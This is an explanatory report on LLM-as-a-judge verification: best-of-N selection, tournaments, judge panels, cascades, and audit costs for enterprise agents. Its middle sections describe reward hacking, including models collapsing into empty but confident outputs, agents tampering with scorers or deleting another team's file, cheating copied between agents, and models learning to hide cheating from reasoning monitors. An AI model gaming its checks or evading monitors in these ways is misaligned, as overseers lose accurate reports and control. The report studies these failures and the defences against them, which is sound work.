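Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repetitions, p(v<sub>g</sub>) is the probability of score token g, and φ(v<sub>g</sub>) is the value of that score. In the main experiments, the judge rates two runs side by side, each on a 20-level scale. It does this 24 times per pair, eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets every requirement, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors.

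Kwok and colleagues tested each part of the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a successful run gets a higher score than a failed run on the same task.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use 20 score tokens instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Average 16 readings instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Combine three criteria instead of using the best one | 76.4% | 78.3% |

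These gains can't be added together, since each change ends at about 78%. Some of the changes can also substitute for others. A single reading of the probabilities was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary scores, so it improves accuracy with little computation.

Removing ties has a cost, though. In one example, two agents had to speed up a slow database query, and only one of the results passed the hidden test. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, an ordinary judge preferred the successful run 12 times and tied 88 times. Using the probabilities on a 20-level scale, the judge preferred the successful run 77 times and the failed one 23 times. That beats breaking the ties at random, which would be right about 56 times. But the ordinary judge never preferred the failed run, so its ties were a useful sign of doubt. A company that can send close cases to a person could treat small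 differences in score as ties. (The labels in this example are also uncertain, because Terminal-Bench (2026) has since rewritten the task to fix a mismatch between its instructions and its tests.)

The method needs token probabilities, which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash to score. With one reading, pairwise accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

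### Limiting the number of comparisons

Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues use a tournament that needs far fewer:

1. Arrange the 20 candidates in a random circle and compare each with its two neighbours. This takes 20 comparisons.
2. Choose the two candidates with the best results as pivots.
3. Compare each of the other 18 candidates with both pivots (36 comparisons), and the pivots with each other (1 comparison).
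4. Pick the candidate with the best average result over all its comparisons.

The total is 57 comparisons, or slightly fewer in practice, because some of the pairs in step 3 have already met in the circle.

The circle also offsets position bias, because each candidate appears first in one of its two comparisons and second in the other. If the judge adds half a point to whichever run comes first, each candidate gets that bonus once and its opponent gets it once. Step 3 doesn't balance the order, so a company would still have to run those comparisons in both orders.

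A narrow win counts for less than a clear one. The method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and converts the difference between them into a preference:

preference for A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The scores of 4.4 and 3.6 become 0.85 and 0.65, so A gets 0.55 of a win and B gets 0.45.

In a test with 20 runs per task, a single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. A tournament with one pivot raised this to 65.8%, and comparing every pair raised it to 67.4%. The one-pivot tournament gave almost 90% of the gain from comparing every pair, with a fifth of the comparisons.

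### How much selection gained

On Terminal-Bench, choosing among five GPT-5.5 runs raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%. That is a gain of about three tasks out of 89, whereas perfect selection would have gained eight. In an earlier version of the work, Kwok and colleagues reported a rise from 81.8% to 86.4% with Claude Opus 4.6.

The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the candidates were one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen runs solved 78.2% of tasks. The three models averaged 76.1%, and always choosing a correct run when there was one would have given 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so running two more models and a verifier added only 1.4 points. Differences this small mean little on that benchmark, because *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that neighbouring agents in its top ten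 differ by less than the errors in its tests.

On MedAgentBench, which uses simulated patient records, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%. The largest improvement was on RoboRewardBench, where a judge picks which of two videos shows a robot making more progress. Token probabilities and repeated readings gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for ordinary scores from the same model.

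These were record results when Kwok and colleagues published them in July 2026, but the coding scores no longer stand out. Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, which raised one agent's score by 12 points, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the previous version. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* with 87.4%. OpenAI has reported 91.9% for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that uses several agents, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Snorkel AI has archived version 2.1, and the best score on the much harder version 4.1 is 71.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, CodingFleet, a vendor of AI coding tools, lists Claude Fable 5 at 93.9%.

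Selection can still help a cheaper model perform about as well as a more expensive one. With LLM-as-a-Verifier selecting among five of its runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.0% on version 2.1, about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

### Why repetition can't remove shared errors

Mahmud and Apollo Research found that asking the same judge again does little to correct errors it makes every time. Averaging K of its scores divides the variance of the random error by K but leaves the bias unchanged.

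Averaging repeated scores can even make the choice worse, because it reduces random variation but not the judge's bias. Suppose a correct run deserves 16 out of 20 and an incorrect one deserves 14, but the judge always adds three points to the incorrect run because its final summary sounds confident. Each score also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the judge scores each run once, the correct run scores higher 43% of the time. Averaging 16 scores per run lowers this to 24%, and averaging 100 lowers it to 4%.

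Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one sentence follows from the other. The correct answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

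The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on a pair, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

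These results may overstate the problem for a company's work. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. A company also needs labelled cases to identify the best judge. Without them, a panel is a reasonable choice, because earlier research that Kohli cites found panels beat the average judge.

### Combining different kinds of verifier

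Giving better verifiers more weight can help when some are much better than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a system that does this, and fits curves to show how accuracy changes with the number of candidates. For 8-billion-parameter models on college-level questions, the curves level off at 74% for picking the most common answer, 81% for a plain average of the verifiers' scores and 85% for Weaver. A perfect chooser would reach 99%. Weighting helped less in Kohli's study, where it closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

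Verifiers that use different evidence are less likely to share errors. *LatentSift* (2026), a system for choosing among code changes, combines a model that reads the candidates with existing tests and new tests written by a model. For the billing change, a clear explanation might lead the model reading the candidates to rate a wrong fix highly, but a test that charges 9,000 won would still fail if the amount were wrong.

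*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to check the files that each run left behind. One agent lists the requirements from the task description, without seeing the candidate's account of its work. Other agents propose checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted".

The test used five runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on 3, so choosing among runs mattered on only the other 36.

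| Method | Tasks solved, of 89 | Tasks solved, of the 36 where the choice mattered |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written scores from GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect chooser | 86 | 36 |

Agent-as-a-Verifier leads by about two tasks over the version of LLM-as-a-Verifier that uses token probabilities, which are the main point of that method. Sun and colleagues emphasise the six-task lead over the version in the top row, which uses the same model but not token probabilities. Agent-as-a-Verifier also got credit whenever a successful run tied for first place. A company would have to pick one of the tied runs, and it might pick a failed one.

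The system made several kinds of mistakes. On two tasks, it accepted a failed run as successful. On two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read a requirement too literally. On another two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

The same system can also check an agent's claims while the agent is working, so the agent can correct its mistakes. This raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 63 to 73 out of 87, but the runs took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same extra computation on more attempts would have worked as well.

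### Dividing a budget between generating and checking

If a company checks every candidate, the number it can afford is its budget divided by the cost of generating and checking one, as *NOVA* (2026) sets out. Suppose each attempt at the hard task above costs $1 to generate, and each check costs $0.50 with the weaker verifier or $2 with the better one.

| Budget | Weaker verifier | Better verifier |
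|---|---|---|
| $12 | 8 attempts, 65% correct | 4 attempts, 54% correct |
| $60 | 40 attempts, 70% correct | 20 attempts, 82% correct |

With the small budget, the company does better with the check that takes less computation, because it needs more attempts to have a good chance of getting a correct one. With the large budget, it almost certainly has a correct attempt already, so it should use the better check.

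The company can rank the candidates with a score that takes little computation and run the more demanding verifier on only the top few. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) points out that any fixed number of attempts and checks will be too high for easy tasks or too low for hard ones. In *CoBa* (2026), the system instead decides after each step whether to generate another candidate, run a light or a demanding check, or stop, depending on the scores so far, how much the answers vary and how much of the budget remains. For the billing change, a simple version would be to stop as soon as a candidate passes a trusted test suite, and to do a detailed review only when several candidates pass but behave differently.

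Which partial solutions a verifier checks can matter more than how many it checks. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compared ways of checking partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. A selective method reached 51.8% accuracy with 54 verifier calls, while checking everything reached 45.0% with 64. Current models score far higher on such problems, so the result is useful mainly as a comparison of the two methods.

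If the agent revises its answers in response to the verifier's feedback, the company should also count the correct answers that become wrong. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) calls these changes "harmful flips". Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and checking leads it to fix 6 wrong answers but spoil 4 right ones, for a net gain of only two tasks. Checking fewer answers might avoid some harmful flips and reduce the computation used for verification, but the whole system could still be inefficient. The company should therefore also test whether giving the agent more time on its first attempt would produce the same accuracy with less total computation.

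## Training models against a verifier and how they learn to game it

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's scores to change a model so that it produces more of whatever the verifier accepts, whereas best-of-N selection uses the verifier to choose among the model's attempts without changing the model. AI developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning and coding models, and a company can do the same with an open model and its own verifier. If the verifier has a weakness, the model may learn to earn high scores without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

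### How a verdict changes the model

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

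advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The program adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the refund agent attempts a practice request eight times and the judge passes three attempts, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each passed attempt then gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failed one gets −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request.

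The formula depends only on the verdict, so an incorrect attempt that passes is reinforced as much as a correct one. If the verifier's errors are random, correct attempts still earn a higher reward on average, and the difference is Youden's J. For example, the refund judge passed 95% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones, so their average rewards are 0.95 and 0.40, a difference of 0.55. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it as long as J is above zero.

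### How a rare error comes to dominate

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Suppose the agent handles 40% of practice requests correctly, and in 0.1% of runs it does no work but writes a confident summary. The judge passes 80% of the correct runs, 10% of the ordinary failures and all of the runs with no work. Assume for simplicity that each round of training makes the agent imitate the runs that passed, so each type's new share is proportional to its old share times its pass rate.

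| Round | Correct | Ordinary failures | Empty but persuasive | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 59.9% | 0.1% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 80% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 80% |
| 20 | 82.2% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 84% |
| 30 | 33.1% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 93% |
| 40 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 99% |

Training works very well at first because ordinary failures disappear. After that, the pass rate keeps rising while the agent gets worse. Measuring the judge beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem. The empty runs add only 0.15 percentage points to the judge's initial false acceptance rate of about 10%, and a random sample of 200 runs would have an 82% chance of containing none of them.

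The empty runs overtake the correct ones because the judge fails 20% of correct runs. If it passed every correct run, the empty runs would have no advantage and their share would level off at about 0.25%. Empty runs also overtake correct ones sooner on hard tasks. If the agent had handled only 1% of requests correctly at the start, they would have done so after 11 rounds instead of 27.

Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic tasks and trained models against it. When the checker passed any answer with one particular feature, the trained model's true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model produced the feature before training and how much extra reward the feature earned.

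### What noisy rewards do to training

The table shows results from several experiments that Gupta and Joshi compiled. The tasks differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Error in the reward | Score with the error | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random: reversed verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Random: mostly false rejections of code, J = 0.3 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
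| Random: mostly false acceptances of code, J = 0.3 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Natural: correct mathematical answers rejected by rules | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Planted: a flaw the model can exploit | 0.6 | 85.6 |

At the same J, false acceptances lowered performance by 6.2 points and false rejections by 4.8, both small drops compared with the damage from the exploitable flaw. But random errors aren't always harmless. A Llama model collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of its questions were reversed. Almost all of the training studies in the survey used Qwen models, so other models may be less tolerant of such errors.

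False rejections can also teach strange habits. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

A more demanding verifier can improve training. Wang and colleagues, who built the *PRIME* benchmark, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a verifier that required a sound derivation as well as the right answer. The model scored 7.3 to 9.1 points higher on three sets of competition problems than one trained by checking only the answers. They found that a verifier's accuracy on *PRIME* closely predicted how much it improved training.

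Other experiments found a weaker connection. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. A process reward model that had withstood deliberate attacks could still be gamed once another model trained against it. A company can therefore reasonably shortlist verifiers by their accuracy on saved outputs, but it still needs a short trial run with correct labels to see whether the true score rises with the reward.

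### Weaknesses of judge models under pressure

Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. In tests that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3-70B accepted such replies 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%. Both models are old, but larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting these replies. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the same empty phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers.

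Judges can also reward wording instead of reasoning. After one model trained against a process reward model, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers. Judges can reward length too. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to build web pages, using a judge that looked at the code and screenshots. The models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. This didn't happen with a judge that clicked through the working page in a browser.

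A stronger judge may only make the gaming harder to notice. Models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write text that also scored highly with the separate judge the researchers used as their standard.

The rubric can also be at fault, and a better judge can't fix one that leaves out what people care about. In one experiment on medical answers, a strong judge did not become more likely to credit answers for criteria they hadn't met, but judges that didn't see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts.

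### Why the training reward and the deployed reviewer should differ

OpenAI uses separate checks for training its coding models and for reviewing developers' code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms, because no developer has to read them. The training check can also use extra task information, such as exact requirements. The deployed reviewer needs to avoid false alarms and often has to infer what the developer wanted.

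They warn that a single verifier could fail at both jobs. A generator that learns to score well with it may become overly cautious or adopt a style that frustrates developers. The experiments on code support reducing false acceptances first, but the difference was only 1.4 points, and in the refund example false rejections gave the empty runs their advantage. OpenAI reports no experiment comparing one shared verifier with two separate ones.

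If a company used the same model for training and review, with a strict threshold for training and a looser one for review, any mistake that passed in training would also pass review. After training, the generator's remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that this model can't detect. In the refund example, the judge would approve 99% of the runs by round 40 if the company also used it for the final check.

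### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using.

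| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

(The Claude and Grok figures are from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).)

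The scenarios aren't a random sample of company work, so these figures don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular business. The differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model, but the rates also depend on the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1% of runs in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

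*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy cheating from one another. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

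Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models received no training during the experiment, so reading the submissions was enough to change their behaviour.

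The effect varied between models. After a single accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's share rose less steeply, to 58% from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Correct code could never pass every test in these problems, so the experiments don't show how often agents copy cheating when honest work can succeed.

Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. A reviewer running the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated. Keeping rejected cheats out of records that other agents read would be sensible, although Vaid didn't test this.

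### Defences and the evidence for them

Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Code written to produce one expected answer will usually fail on other inputs. However, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a judge model was very good at detecting clear cheating on programming problems, and that hidden tests added little.

Hidden tests also don't show whether an agent copied a correct solution. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit in which the coding company Cursor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. A company therefore has to restrict what the agent can access. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, closing loopholes in the graders for agent tasks reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

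A company can combine tests with a check of how the agent reached its result. The Qwen Team used a monitor to look for shortcuts in each run, such as finding the original fix online, and reduced the reward when it found one. During training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, and the team added them to the monitor's list. Across three coding benchmarks, the share of runs that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the team used the same monitor for the penalties and the measurements, so a passing run with a shortcut the monitor missed would count as a pass without one.

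Retraining a judge on its failures can help in the same way. In an experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, retraining reduced the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found replies that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

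Penalties can backfire if they teach the model to hide its cheating. Rogero describes this happening when developers made a monitor of the model's written reasoning part of the reward. A company should keep at least one monitor out of training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade it.

People should also read some of the highest-scoring outputs, because successful exploits are concentrated among them. At round 10 of the refund example, the agent is still 98% accurate, but someone who read 50 randomly chosen passes would have a 76% chance of finding at least one empty run. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from its agent evaluations, but warned that its search tool could have missed others.

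Models struggle to find cheating in long records of agent runs. Meta's HackBench contains 169 runs with an average of 264 commands each, and typically only one command is part of the cheating. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best model scored 64.9 out of 100 at locating those commands. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measures cheating on command-line tasks in another way, by planting loopholes that record their own use. This method doesn't rely on a judge, but it detects only the use of planted loopholes.

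Audits matter even more if the company uses old runs as training examples. In one experiment, only 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, but two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Removing examples that passed the verifier without succeeding at the task prevented this.

### Should a model check its own family's work?

A reviewer can be useful even if it comes from the same family as the model it checks. The same-model reviewer in Vaid's experiment caught almost every cheat, but those cheats broke an explicit rule and were visible in the code. A mistaken assumption about the task is harder to catch, because the reviewer may make the same one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. Using a reviewer from a different family helps, although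 Kohli's nine judges from seven families still made many of the same errors.

Training adds the risk that a model learns to game its own checks, a risk Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for at OpenAI. The risk is greatest when a model's own judgement is the only source of reward. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model earned rewards for agreeing with its own most common answer. The share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. A little outside evidence can prevent much of this damage. When researchers used Lean to check the most common answer first, training worked almost as well as with known answers (average scores of 35.4 and 35.6).

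A company can therefore use a model from the generator's family to look for faults, provided it measures that model's false acceptance rate on the generator's work and bases the final verdict on other evidence where it can. For the billing change, the reviewer might suggest checking Korean won, but whether the code passes should depend on the result of charging 9,000 won.

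## Running verification at enterprise volume

Suppose a company's agents complete 50,000 runs a day, and its verifier flags 3% of them for a person to check. At 10 minutes each, those 1,500 reviews take 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 31 people.

### How the threshold sets the workload

The table shows three thresholds for the same verifier, assuming that 2% of runs (1,000 a day) are faulty. The medium threshold produces the 3% flag rate given above.

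| Threshold | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Hours of review | Faulty runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 600 | 245 (0.5%) | 141 | 400 |
| Medium | 800 | 700 (1.4%) | 250 | 200 |
| Strict | 900 | 2,450 (5%) | 558 | 100 |

Moving from the lenient to the medium threshold catches 200 more faults for 109 more hours of work, or about 33 minutes per fault. Moving from medium to strict takes about three hours of work per extra fault, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs the company more than that labor. A better verifier could reduce the work without missing more faults. If it flagged half as many correct runs at the medium threshold, it would save 58 hours a day.

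### Arranging checks in order of cost

Most runs don't need a person, or even a strong model. Companies usually start with code that checks every run against records and rules. A small judge model then looks at what the code can't settle, a strong judge takes the doubtful or costly cases, and a person decides the rest. The expected cost per run is:

cost = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + p₁p₂p₃c₄

Each c is the cost of one check at that stage, and each p is the share of runs that the stage sends on instead of settling. The prices and shares in this example are invented.

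| Stage | Runs per day | Cost per run | Daily cost | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50,000 | $0.001 | $50 | 60% |
| Small judge | 30,000 | $0.01 | $300 | 20% |
| Strong judge | 6,000 | $0.20 | $1,200 | 25% |
| Person | 1,500 | $10 | $15,000 | |

The total cost is $16,550 a day, or 33 cents per run, and 91% of it pays for human review. Halving the price of the strong judge would save $600 a day. If the strong judge sent 20% of its cases to human reviewers instead of 25%, the company would save $3,000 a day, so a more expensive model may be worth its price if it settles more cases correctly.

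The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. If 200 faulty runs get through each day and each costs $50 to fix, that adds $10,000 a day. An early stage that accepts too many faulty runs will look cheap, because no later stage checks the runs it accepted.

### When a judge should decline to decide

A judge can return "unsure" instead of a verdict, which sends the case to the next stage. If a human review costs $10 and a wrong verdict costs $50, sending the case to a person saves money on average when the judge has more than a 20% (10/50) chance of being wrong. If a wrong verdict costs $800, the threshold falls to 1.25%. This assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The company has to test the second assumption on labelled cases.

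*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for using an expensive verifier only when a cheaper one is unsure. The cheaper verifier was JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. JEV compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If its average confidence reached a threshold, its verdict stood, and otherwise GPT-6 Astra decided. A thousand verdicts cost about 4 cents with JEV and $12 with GPT-6 Astra.

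| Material | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Both in sequence | Passed to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| Hard questions with right answers, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets of such questions, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The sequence stayed close to GPT-6's accuracy throughout, but it saved less where JEV was weaker. A company checking calculations or code should expect savings closer to those in the lower rows. In a live test on 510 pairs from the first two rows, the sequence had a median delay of 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone, but the slowest 5% of cases took over four seconds with either method.

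A company needs labelled examples from its own work to set the threshold. Li, Miao and colleagues first chose the loosest threshold that lost no more than two points of accuracy on a small labelled sample. In simulations, thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points on other cases 40 to 50% of the time. That failure rate fell to about 5%, with roughly 100 labels, when they required even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. It fell to under 1% when they set a separate threshold for each type of material.

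A judge's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy when something misleads it. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. On general responses with no reference material, JEV and two GPT models agreed with human labels only 54 to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was above 90%, so no confidence threshold would help there.

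A sequence also can't correct errors that both judges make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), sequences matched the best language-model judge on seven datasets for 6 to 47% of its cost. But their largest accuracy gain over the best single judge was about four points, on data where that judge was weak.

Some systems let a company set a target for how often their verdicts agree with people's, and decline to decide cases that would put the target at risk. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a sequence of three judges that settled 93% of cases with a target of 70% agreement. The weakest judge handled over half. Stricter targets left more cases undecided, and 70% would be far too low for payments.

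*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step before a case reaches a person. When the judge model has low confidence in its verdict, it searches the web for evidence, and it abstains only if its confidence is still low. A judge checking a refund could query the payments table instead. If confidence is low because the judge lacks a fact, a lookup will help more than a stronger model.

### Checks before an action and checks after it

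A blocking check runs before the action and can stop it, while a later check can only prompt someone to correct the result. Which one a company needs depends on whether it can undo the action, how long the customer can wait, and how much harm a false rejection would do.

| Action | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $800 | Rules and a judge before payment; a person if in doubt | The money is hard to recover |
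| Refund of $8 | Rules before payment; a judge afterwards | A review costs more than the refund |
| Message to a customer | A judge before sending | Nobody can unsend it, and two seconds' delay is acceptable |
| Label on a support ticket | A sample afterwards | Anyone can change it |

When a blocking check needs human review, the delay can grow from seconds to hours, especially at night. As a compromise, the company can schedule payments an hour ahead so that slower checks can finish before the money leaves. It also has to decide what happens if the judge is unavailable. Stopping all refunds would be safe but disruptive, so it might approve small ones using only the rules.

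Netflix uses a blocking judge to check the short texts that explain why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system handled hundreds of thousands of texts a week during a five-week test. When a text failed, the system sent the judge's reason back to the generator, which could retry up to three times. Over 75% of the texts passed within that limit, and Netflix dropped the rest. The models cost a few thousand dollars a week in total.

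Dropping a text does little harm because the recommendation still works without it, but retries carry a risk. If a judge accepts 10% of faulty texts and a generator produces four faulty texts in a row, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 34%, assuming independent errors. A company that allows retries should therefore measure false acceptances separately for outputs that passed only after revision.

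### Auditing the runs that passed

Reviewing only flagged runs reveals false rejections but not false acceptances. Complaints reveal some false acceptances, but they are biased towards underpaid refunds, as described earlier. To measure how often false acceptances occur, the company has to check a random sample of the runs that passed.

At the medium threshold, 48,500 runs pass each day and 200 of them (0.4%) are faulty. Auditing 60 of them takes 10 hours a day. After five days, the company has audited 300 runs and should expect to have found one or two faults, with a 29% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 485 faulty runs a day. After 100 days, it should have found about 25 faults, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 0.3% to 0.6%.

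The company can learn more from the same effort by auditing risky runs more heavily, provided it weights the results. Suppose 1,000 of the passed runs are large refunds. Auditors check 100 of these and find two faults, then check 200 of the other 47,500 runs and find one. Each audited large refund stands for 10 runs, and each of the others stands for 237.5. The estimate is therefore 2 × 10 + 1 × 237.5, or about 258 faulty runs, whereas applying the raw rate of 3 in 300 to all passed runs would give 485. (With so few faults, either figure is very rough.)

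Netflix audits about 300 texts a week, and at least three people label each one. The sample gives extra weight to newer titles and includes texts that passed without revision, texts that passed after revision and texts that Netflix dropped. Nobody reviews dropped texts in normal operation, so Netflix would miss false rejections if the audit left them out.

### Cost and delay at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives unusually full figures for a verifier in daily use. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs up to seven specialised reviewing agents on each proposed code change. A coordinating agent removes duplicate and doubtful findings, then approves changes with minor warnings and blocks those with a critical problem.

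Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98, while 1% of reviews cost more than $4.45. At an average of $1.19 per review, the month's total comes to about $156,000, or $3.25 per change. The cost per change is higher because developers often revised a change, which triggered another review.

Cloudflare saves money by matching the review to the risk. Changes of up to 10 lines usually get two agents and cost 20 cents per review on average. Changes of 11 to 100 lines usually get four agents and cost 67 cents. Longer changes, and any change to security-sensitive files, get the full set of agents and cost $1.68. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one from the same family. That keeps reviews running, but the older model may have different error rates, so the log should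 record which model produced each verdict.

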